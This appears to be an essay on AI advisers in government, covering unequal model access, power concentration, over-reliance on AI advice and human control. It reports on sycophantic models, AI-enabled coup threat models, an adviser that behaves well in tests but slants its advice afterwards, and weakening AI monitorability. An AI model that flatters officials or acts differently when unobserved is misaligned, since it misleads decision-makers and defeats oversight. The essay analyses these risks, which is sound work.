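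People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the average price was about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, so tougher instructions probably wouldn't have made up for a weaker model.

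The employees hardly noticed the gap. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

Anthropic assigned the models at random, so this is good evidence that the better model caused the better prices. But the stakes were low, and the traders were colleagues with little reason to exploit each other. The gap could be wider between hostile companies, though they might also be better at spotting it. Still, someone with a weak adviser usually sees only the deal they got and has no second market to compare it with.

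### How a few could get better advice

The simplest advantage is getting a stronger model sooner. AI companies can use their own models before anyone else, and according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, they already deploy some without releasing them to the public.

Richer organisations can also buy more computing time for each question. At Google's December 2026 prices for Gemini 4 Carbon, an analysis that reads 2 million tokens and writes 100,000 costs about $10, which almost any organisation can afford. Running it 1,000 times costs $10,000, and a company that did so for 100 questions a week would spend $1 million a week.

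Forethought warns that if larger budgets keep buying better results from these tools, those who can afford the strongest foresight could use it to outmanoeuvre or manipulate others. But extra spending soon stops helping if it only buys repeats of the same forecast. For example, a forecast might have an average squared error of 0.02, measured against the best possible estimate, with half of this coming from mistakes every run makes. Averaging eight runs would cut the error to about 0.011, and averaging 800 would cut it only to 0.010. The richer user would pay 100 times as much for an improvement of about 0.001. A large budget probably helps more when each run does different work, such as reading different documents or testing different plans.

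Private data may be harder to match than computing time. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that organisations such as the US government, Google and OpenAI have huge stores of data, which they can use both to train better models and to discover new facts. For example, a foreign ministry's own AI adviser can read diplomatic cables that outside advisers can't.

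Finally, organisations differ in their ability to act on advice. A large company can quickly pass a good plan to its lawyers, engineers and lobbyists, while a charity with two employees may not have time to read it. Hadshar expects AI to widen this difference. Today a billionaire who wants more work done has to find, persuade and organise people, which is slow. AI workers would remove most of those obstacles, so the billionaire could turn money into research and action much faster.

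### Who had access to what in late 2026

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, and Kavukcuoglu (2026) called it the company's strongest model in *Gemini 4 Carbon*. Google gave it first to a select group of cybersecurity defenders, then opened it to paying developers, businesses and subscribers on 10 November (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). The subscription starts at $100 a month in the United States, with daily limits on using the model in Google Search.

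The US government can get models earlier still. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give it access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). The administration had not published the framework by October, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered, whether companies could share those models with other governments, or whether officials were allowed to use them for advice as well as test them for dangers.

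| Kind of access | Who has it | Compared with paying customers |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | The AI company's own staff | Ahead, usually by an unpublished amount |
| US framework | US government | Up to 30 days ahead |
| Carbon's limited release | Selected cybersecurity defenders | 13 days ahead |
| Open-weight models | Anyone with suitable computers | Some months behind |

Companies may limit early access for good reasons and still favour organisations that are already powerful. The forum post *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* describes Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave companies including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase privileged access to the Mythos model for defensive use. It makes sense to give a model that is good at finding security flaws to the owners of important systems first. But unless the developer restricts how these organisations use the model, they can also use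 its other capabilities before others can.

Governments can also lose access to an AI adviser they already use. According to Conner, the US Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models on 12 June, and they were unavailable until 1 July. The directive aimed to stop foreign use, as Hendrix (2026) explains in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. A foreign ministry that relied on either model would have lost its adviser for nearly three weeks because of a US decision. An open-weight model is weaker, but nobody can remotely switch off a copy that the ministry runs on its own computers.

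### What a six-month lead is worth

The best models' Brier scores on ForecastBench had been improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, a six-month lead corresponds to an improvement of 0.008, and the 30 days in the US framework to about 0.001.

If one forecaster knows everything a rival knows and more, the expected gap between their Brier scores on a question is the square of the difference between their probabilities. A gap of 0.008 therefore corresponds to a difference of about nine percentage points, such as saying 59% when the rival says 50%.

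This advantage is small on a single decision. If the two bet at even odds, the better forecaster wins 59% of the time instead of 50%. The rival would need to compare nearly 500 such forecasts to be reasonably sure that the difference wasn't luck, which is another reason it might not notice.

The advantage can grow over many decisions. A trader who makes 100 independent bets like this one, staking 5% of their money each time, has about a 94% chance of ending up ahead and typically finishes with a little more than twice their starting money. But this assumes that other people keep offering even odds. In a real market, the trader's own bets would push the price towards 59% and shrink the advantage.

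A small advantage from better AI advice compounds most when the user faces many similar decisions, can reinvest the gains, and has rivals who don't adjust. A large company's pricing and purchasing might meet these conditions. A government deciding whether to sign a treaty makes only one decision, so slightly better advice is unlikely to determine the outcome.

A one-time lead can also matter if rivals have no chance to respond. Suppose an AI company foresees a chip shortage two months before its competitors do and buys the next two years' supply. The competitors may soon make equally good forecasts, but they will still be short of chips.

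The trend leaves out most of what a strategic adviser does. It doesn't measure whether a system asks the right questions, finds a clever plan or persuades a senator. The test also says little about secret information, which may matter more than the model. Showing the market price to the Forecasting Research Institute's plain models improved their Brier score on market questions by about 0.13, or roughly eight years of progress at the past rate. (Those models couldn't search the web, so the price also told them about news they had missed. Private data would usually help a well-equipped system much less.)

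The value of a lead could also change over time. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) points out that if progress is faster than linear, a fixed delay becomes a growing gap in capability. Suppose capability starts at 100 and doubles every year. After one year the leader has 200 and a rival six months behind has 141, a gap of 59. After three years they have 800 and 566, a gap of 234. The rival has 71% of the leader's capability in both cases, so the delay matters more over time only where the absolute difference decides who wins. In forecasting, the gap might even shrink, because chance limits how accurate anyone can be.

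Skill can make up for some delay in getting access to new models. If a good scaffold is worth about nine months of model progress, as the review of Metaculus analyses estimated, a group with a good scaffold and a six-month-old model could outperform a group with a poor scaffold and the newest model. But the company that built the newest model is likely to use it well.

### Power without a coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar name exclusive access to powerful AI as one of three main ways in which AI could help a small group seize a country. If only a company's leaders or a head of state had systems that were excellent at strategy, persuasion and hacking, the people who might resist would have nothing comparable. (The other two dangers are AI workers that answer only to one leader, and AI systems with secret loyalties.)

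Hadshar thinks power could also become extremely concentrated without a coup. In a scenario she described to 80,000 Hours, the United States still holds elections, but party insiders choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies. Most people have lost their jobs and vote for whoever offers the best state handouts. A few very rich people decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone else hears.

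When the powerful have better AI advisers than everyone else, they understand what is happening sooner and more deeply, even if nobody sets out to deceive the public. They can then use that advantage to deliberately manipulate people or to make deals that buy off possible opponents one at a time. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* warns that companies with good coordination tools might also collude against everyone else.

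Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that almost nobody wants such a future, including most of the people now in power, who would lose out. Hadshar replied that events might move too fast for institutions, or people might not understand them well enough to organise. She also noted that AI companies and the US government already seek dominance, even though this may encourage others to race.

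Her reply explains how resistance could fail, but it doesn't show that failure is likely. She also said that if AI never improved further, she would worry about moderate rather than extreme concentration. Her scenario depends on AI eventually replacing most human labour, which would take away people's power to strike. The advantages visible in late 2026, such as a 13-day head start and a few dollars on a second-hand bike, are weak evidence about what would happen then.

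The bias of an adviser may matter as much as its quality. 80,000 Hours imagines a company called Apex whose models advise both the US government and the public. When the president proposes blocking an Apex merger, the government's models predict that this would cause economic collapse, and the proposal fails. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers hear that the merger serves the national interest, because those advisers are usually weaker models from Apex or the company it wants to merge with.

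### Sharing the best advice

80,000 Hours expects the most powerful people to have better tools than everyone else by default, and sees wide access as the main protection. Forethought agrees that tools for strategic awareness are most likely to do good if many people have them. If a company's customers, regulators and rivals can all get a similar analysis of its plans, the company will find it harder to profit from their ignorance. Forethought's best guess is that building the tools is good overall, but it says this judgement is worth revisiting.

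Releasing a strong model to everyone on the same day would remove the advantage of early access, but not the advantage of private data, and it would do little to reduce advantages in computing time or staff. A public or subsidised adviser could cheaply fill part of the gap. One commercial system charged $8 per forecast. At that price, 100 forecasts a year for each of the 535 members of the US Congress would cost $428,000.

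At prices that low, cost is unlikely to be legislators' main difficulty. They also need staff who can frame good questions, permission to give the system confidential papers, and a reason to trust it. A legislature that bought all its advice from one company would be in a poor position to regulate that company, so legislatures should get advisers from at least two rival developers and compare their answers. The comparison might still miss a bias that benefits the whole AI industry.

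Vaintrob argues that the US government should adopt AI early because it is falling behind the private sector. In April 2025, private job listings were four times as likely as public ones to relate to AI. The Department of Defense accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, which left civilian agencies far behind. Vaintrob blames old computer systems, complicated purchasing rules, a shortage of technical staff and a lack of reward for taking risks. She expects the gap to widen because organisations that use AI successfully gain money and experience that help them use it again.

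A year later, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that adoption had sped up in recent years but that a handful of large agencies still accounted for most of the use. This unevenness could shift power within government. Vaintrob warns that bodies with good AI could take on more and more responsibility simply because they can handle more work, without anyone planning it.

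Congress has to oversee those bodies. Suppose an agency issues 50 long documents a month and a committee's staff can read only ten. If one document contains a serious problem and the staff choose at random, they have a 20% chance of reading it. An AI system that picked the ten most worrying documents, and included the right one 80% of the time, would raise that chance to 80%. Vaintrob suggests such tools for oversight, and others to look for compromises between interest groups or check whether a bill conflicts with existing law.

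In court, a judge hears evidence from both sides, so a rich company with a strong AI adviser may present a better case than its opponent. Paying for the poorer side to use a similar system would fit the way courts already work. If judges had an AI adviser of their own, both sides would need to see its analysis and be able to challenge it, as they can with a witness's testimony.

Early adoption also has risks. Suppliers could gain influence over the institutions that use their systems, and officials could come to want more automation than they can safely manage. Vaintrob argues that waiting makes this worse, because a government that has adopted little AI may end up adopting it in a rush during a crisis, with less testing and a weaker bargaining position. She recommends a few strong safeguards that are easy to follow, since agencies tend to drop burdensome ones under pressure. This is a good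 argument for small trials now, but a weaker one for putting AI at the centre of important decisions.

None of these measures helps much if AI companies keep their best models for internal use. For capabilities too dangerous to release, 80,000 Hours suggests sharing access with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors, and requiring companies to be open about how they use their models.

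A developer could log every use of an unreleased model and let outsiders check the log. An auditor who read a random 1% of the entries would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one of 500 queries about an illegitimate plan, but only an 18% chance of seeing at least one of 20. The auditor would also have to recognise that the query was about such a plan. The people with the most power to misuse a model may also control the log, so a second organisation should keep a copy that they can't edit.

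### The case against wide access

A model that gives excellent strategic advice may also be excellent at breaking into computers or planning an attack. Cybersecurity defenders were deliberately given access to the model Carbon 13 days before attackers could pay for it, so that they could find and fix flaws first. Releasing it to everyone at once would have been fairer to small organisations, but might have put them in more danger.

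The danger depends on how companies share a model. If people use it through the developer's website, the developer can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, although none of these works perfectly. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses control over them, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Advice through a website is therefore the safer way to reach a large public, and open weights are more useful as a backup. A country could use the best foreign service it can get and keep a weaker open-weight model in case someone cuts off its access to that service.

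Some concentration of power might also reduce other risks. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a single AI developer would feel less pressure to neglect safety, and that fewer people would be able to misuse dangerous capabilities. But it argues that regulation and international agreements could achieve much of this, and that the struggle to become the single developer could be very dangerous. It isn't sure whether concentration would increase or reduce other AI risks overall.

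Stricter government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for company executives to seize power, but easier for government officials to do so. Heath (2026) argues in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the June order rests on broad executive discretion and tries to avoid ordinary rulemaking and accountability. If only the executive branch gets models 30 days early, it gains an advantage over Congress and the courts as well as over the companies. Giving congressional committees access on the same day would reduce that advantage, provided they had staff who could use it.

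The more optimistic argument is that competition will spread good advice without much help, because companies that compete for customers have a strong reason to sell their best models soon after building them. For example, three weeks after Carbon's limited release, Google released the slightly better and cheaper Gemini 4 Neon. This argument looks right for late 2026, but it would fail if one company got far ahead and found a model more valuable to use than to sell.

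New technologies have sometimes weakened an old elite but given much of its power to a new one. The printing press helped shift power from the church to city merchants, as 80,000 Hours notes, and factory machines shifted it from landowners to industrialists. An advantage can also outlast the technology that produced it, as it would for a company that bought two years' supply of chips before its rivals foresaw a shortage.

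## How much of governing stays with people

Even if every legislature had an excellent AI adviser, legislators might have less influence over the results than their votes suggest, because an AI system could have worded the question, written the options and picked the best one before anyone voted.

### Who does each step

The table compares eight uses of AI. The negotiators and the treaty inspector are mostly designs, while the other tools exist at least in part.

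| Tool | Who frames the question | Who produces the answer or options | Who can check them | Who decides | What people would lose without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting system | The user, though AI may write the precise version | AI | Anyone, once the event happens | The official who reads the forecast | Cheap forecasts; human forecasters could still make a few |
| Scenario simulator | The user, with AI suggesting details | AI | Nobody fully, though people can read single runs | The official | Hundreds of runs; a workshop could still explore a few paths |
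| AI writers on Community Notes | AI picks posts, partly from users' requests | AI, alongside volunteers | Human raters | A published formula applied to the ratings | About half the notes that X displays |
| AI negotiators and mediator | Each party's leaders | AI | Each party, but without seeing the other's secrets | The parties, who can refuse | A search through thousands of packages |
| AI treaty inspector | The parties, in advance | AI | Hardly anyone, because the records stay secret | The governments | Answers from records that neither side would show the other |
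| Habermas Machine | The organisers | AI, from members' opinions | Members, who criticise and rank drafts | Members choose a text; a public body decides whether to act on it | Drafts in seconds; human mediators could still run small groups |
| OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec | The company | People rank answers; AI and staff propose rules | Outsiders, using the published data | The company | Little; staff could study the responses by hand |
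| Habermolt | Whoever opens the discussion | AI delegates | Each user, though few do | A voting rule applied to the delegates' rankings | Most of the discussion |

People keep the formal decision in every case except Community Notes and Habermolt.

The cases differ much more in who frames the question and who can check the answer. A forecasting system that rewrites a minister's vague question helps frame it. People eventually find out when a forecast was wrong, but they may not find out that a scenario was misleading.

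In the Habermas Machine, a simulated election chooses the few drafts that group members then rank. This step may matter more than the members' own vote. Tessler and colleagues compared versions of the machine with parts removed, and found that the simulated election did the most to produce statements that groups endorsed highly.

The last column also matters for who is really in charge. A ministry's right to reject a forecasting system is much harder to use if the ministry can't go back to human forecasters and has no other way to do the work.

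### Losing influence without losing office

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. It gives two reasons why governments serve people reasonably well today. Citizens steer governments openly, by voting and protesting. Governments also depend on citizens to work, pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, so even a dictator can't neglect or mistreat everyone.

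The second reason may be more important, and AI could weaken it. If AI systems did most of the work and produced most of the tax revenue, a government would lose less by neglecting its citizens' education or ignoring their complaints. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which get their income from oil or similar sources and tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they don't need their taxes.

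Legislatures and oversight boards could remain in place while people had less real control over what they decided. Politicians would still pass laws, but would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Oversight boards would still meet, but might need more AI to understand what they were overseeing. Governments that kept people in these jobs could fall behind rivals that didn't, so each would have a reason to hand a little more of the work to AI.

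Most of this depends on AI replacing human labour across the economy, which a forecasting system or an AI mediator doesn't do. The comparison with oil also has exceptions, such as Norway, which has enormous oil revenues and remains a democracy, probably in part because it was already a stable one when it found the oil. This suggests that the outcome isn't inevitable and that strong controls should be in place before governments stop needing people.

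*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people steadily lose influence. That assumption may not hold, because a society in serious trouble might stop paying for new data centres. But progress could stop only after people had lost too much influence to recover.

The part about advice applies most directly to governance tools, but it is hard to observe. If a minister follows an AI adviser 95% of the time, the advice may be excellent, or the minister may have stopped thinking about it. Researchers need cases where the advice is wrong to tell which is true.

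### Whether people catch bad advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports such a test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compares them with 702 young, university-educated people from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, which was wrong about half the time, and participants could change their answer.

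In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the rates were about 18% and 8%, adjusted for differences between participants such as age and practice scores.

So most people didn't simply follow the advice, and the cadets followed it least. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The public also had more reason to take advice, because they had got only 52% of their practice rounds right, barely better than chance, while the cadets had got 77%.

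The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure probably overstates distrust of AI, because it apparently counts everyone who kept their first answer, even if that answer was already right. The AI was right in only about half the rounds, so taken literally, the figure would mean that people rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations.

Ignoring good advice can still be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

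The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of rounds against 4.6%). Members of the public changed theirs at almost the same rate either way. In this experiment, the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other one. Relying on evidence of testing seems sensible, but it protects officials only if that evidence is reliable.

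The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Habermolt's users behaved similarly outside an experiment. *Habermolt* reports that they never revised 82% of the opinions their delegates wrote.

In forecasting, people seem to mix the AI's view with their own. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people estimated figures for a municipal task, saw recommendations, and then estimated again. When they saw two AI recommendations, they gave their first estimate about a third of the weight in their second. For example, someone who started at 60 and saw two recommendations of 90 would end up at about 80.

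This is far from blind obedience, but two-thirds of the answer now comes from AI. The same researchers tried having an organisation's AI distort its recommendation to offset the errors of an employee's personal AI, which reduced the average error but didn't eliminate it. An organisation that did this would be steering its staff with figures it knew were wrong, and staff would find it even harder to tell whose judgement they were using.

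Real officials have more time and expertise than these participants, and departments to consult, but they also face more decisions and can blame the adviser if something goes wrong. The experiments suggest that rubber-stamping is less automatic than critics fear, but they can't show how common it will be in government.

### Better advice and weaker review

Better AI advice could make people worse at reviewing it. Kahn and colleagues cite a literature review that found people made more errors from over-relying on a system when it was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

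Suppose an AI adviser makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations, and the officials who review them catch half, so 50 get through. A better adviser makes 20 mistakes, but the officials review its recommendations less carefully and catch two, so 18 get through. The decisions have improved, but the officials now prevent two mistakes instead of 50, although they still sign all 1,000 decisions.

Both supporters and critics can cite this example. Someone who cares only about results should prefer the second arrangement, at least while the adviser's advice remains good. But the adviser may get worse, or face a new kind of problem, after the officials have lost the habit of checking its advice.

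Speed adds to the problem. An official who gets 40 recommendations in an eight-hour day can spend 12 minutes on each, but one who gets 400 has only 72 seconds. Faster analysis could instead leave more time for thought, but in the 2026 war against Iran, the US military apparently used at least some of the time it saved to make more decisions. Kahn and colleagues describe how its Maven Smart System reportedly got targeting information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and they call AI support a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short period.

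Maven also illustrates how switching off such a system could leave too few people to do its work. Before that war, an Army unit using Maven with 20 people had performed about as well as a targeting cell in the Iraq War that needed more than 2,000 support staff. A ministry that cut its analysts on that scale could not replace them in the week its AI adviser failed.

The loss of skill could begin before the AI is good enough to do the job, because employers and students stop investing in abilities they expect AI to replace. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment." If young diplomats expect AI to do most of the bargaining by 2030, fewer will spend years learning to negotiate, even if they turn out to be wrong.

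This seems plausible, but the experiments on reliance were too short to show whether skills fade. Some tools could also help people practise. *Agora* (2026) presents a system that teaches people to find consensus by working with AI personas based on real people's voices, instead of writing the consensus for them. A citizens' assembly might train with a similar system and then hold its discussion without AI. Members would keep the skill, though the assembly would save less time than with the Habermas Machine.

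### The case for accepting the help

People could lose control even if they turn down AI advice. If companies develop AI faster than officials can understand it, the companies will settle many questions before governments get to them. Forethought argues that people will find gradual disempowerment very difficult to notice or stop without a better awareness of where events are heading. AI forecasts and analysis could provide that awareness.

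The first half of this argument fits the record of slow legislation, and forecasting systems are now accurate enough to help. The second half is untested, since no government seems to have used such a tool to notice that it was losing control of something. Forethought also expects that a good enough forecasting system could become "almost mandatory" to consult. Officials would find a mistake harder to defend if they had ignored the system than if they had followed it.

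AI could also let more people take part. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) divides online deliberation into four stages: collecting views, reflecting, exchanging arguments and drawing them together. It argues that AI can support people at each stage while they supply the views, argue with each other and reach their own conclusions. The Habermas Machine only partly fits this description, and Habermolt fits it much less.

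People can vote on more issues and still think less about each one. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) warns that AI will make citizen-initiated referendums cheaper and more frequent by drafting proposals, helping to gather signatures and tailoring arguments to each voter. A voter who spends ten hours a year studying ballot measures has two hours for each of five measures, but only 12 minutes for each of 50. Altman's main example is an invented European referendum in 2029, so he is describing a possibility rather than an observed trend. He recommends safeguards such as independent audits and publicly run AI platforms so that AI supports deliberation instead of replacing it.

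Supporters also argue that people can keep the choices about values and leave the technical work to AI. Zaghouani suggests doing this for group statements by having facilitators and participants' representatives sign a document before a discussion starts. The document would limit how much weight the software may give to overall agreement, minority views and other goals, and the signers could then argue openly about those weights.

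However, work that looks technical can also involve value choices. For example, people could choose how much weight to give safety but let an AI system decide what counts as a serious incident, and the AI's decision might affect the result more. A strict division in which people choose the values and AI determines the facts is therefore unlikely to work, and people need some way to challenge the details of what the AI decides.

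Zaghouani would let each participant challenge at least three clauses per round, and give extra challenges to people from small opinion groups. With 1,000 participants, that allows more than 3,000 challenges per round. Resolving them all at five minutes each would take over 250 hours of staff time. People would have to do much of this checking, which would use up some of the time that AI was meant to save. Organisers would be tempted to have another AI system judge the challenges, but Zaghouani cites a study with 2,000 expert evaluations in which AI judges consistently overrated AI-written answers and overlooked safety problems.

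### The people who stay away

AI can widen participation only if people are willing to join. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a survey of 1,850 people in Germany about tasks in running a public discussion, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. Each person read descriptions of six tasks, three randomly attributed to AI and three to people.

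People's willingness to take part was 0.30 points lower when AI did the task, against an average of 3.95. Their ratings of the discussion's quality were 0.29 points lower, against an average of 4.16. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the "AI penalty". It is modest, at about 15% and 22% of the standard deviation of people's answers. People particularly disliked having AI summarise and organise arguments, which many researchers consider its most promising use, but they didn't mind AI fact-checkers.

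The penalty grew by 0.13 points for each extra point on a scale of how risky people thought AI was, and would have been zero for someone about 2.3 points less worried than average. This is a particular problem for consultations about AI, because the people who object to it most may be the ones who stay away.

For example, organisers might invite 500 people who are worried about AI and 500 who aren't. If 8% of the worried people and 10% of the others accept, the worried group makes up 40 of the 90 participants, or 44% instead of half. That could reverse a close vote on whether to slow AI development.

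The Habermas Machine's participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, so some of the dislike may disappear once people try a tool. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch accept this, since their respondents only read descriptions. They reply that most people must decide whether to join before trying one, which seems right. Organisers could offer a human-run group as an alternative, or choose participants so that their attitudes to AI match the public's.

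### Advisers that flatter or mislead

An official can also lose influence by hearing mostly what they want to hear. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,500 people consulted a language model on 30 kinds of task, including support for public policies and stock-market forecasts. In all 30, the model was more agreeable than disagreeable and more flattering than critical. A minister who already leaned towards a new AI law would probably hear too little about its flaws.

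Flattery doesn't always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person, or had no discussion. Participants found the chatbots more trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human advisers, but donations didn't differ between the groups. This is reassuring about decisions where people know their own values, but it is weaker evidence about technical questions on which an official has no firm view.

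A more serious danger is an adviser that gives sound advice during tests and slanted advice afterwards. People would have to catch it in use, and this is getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a UK government research body, found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected. Developers typically use one AI system to monitor another, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), so part of this checking has already moved to AI.

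### What human control would require

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails" that he wants the G20 group of major economies to adopt. Under these, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks, and the public should be able to trust that AI does good.

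Burnham was mainly worried about AI that improves itself with little human involvement, and he didn't propose rules for AI advisers. But governments may use AI advisers to negotiate and enforce the agreement he wants, so it makes sense to hold those advisers to the same standard. That standard will be hard to meet. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the AI Security Institute said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

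Forecasting systems come closest to meeting the first guardrail, because their errors show up in a public record and officials can ignore their forecasts. Habermolt lets users step in, but few do. A sealed treaty inspector would have the most trouble meeting it, since the secrecy that makes the inspector acceptable to both sides also prevents outsiders from checking its answers. The parties could at least test it on invented records that contain known violations.

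A ministry could test its own officials in a similar way, by planting known mistakes among an AI adviser's recommendations and counting how many the officials catch before anyone acts on them. Twenty planted mistakes would give only a rough estimate, since an official who caught 12 might have a true success rate of about 40% to 80%. Even a rough estimate is better than assuming that officials have checked every recommendation they sign. If the score was low, the ministry would have reason to slow the rate at which officials receive recommendations.

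Stepping in also requires people who can do the work without the AI. Each year, a ministry could make some forecasts and conduct some negotiations without AI, to check that it could keep going if its AI adviser failed. Paying people to do work that software does faster would be an obvious target for budget cuts. A government might also fear falling behind rivals that had already made those cuts.

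An international agreement could ease that pressure if every country promised to keep people capable of doing the work. But countries would struggle to check whether others were keeping that promise. An inspector can count analysts and read procedures, but can't easily tell whether a foreign minister thought about a recommendation before approving it.
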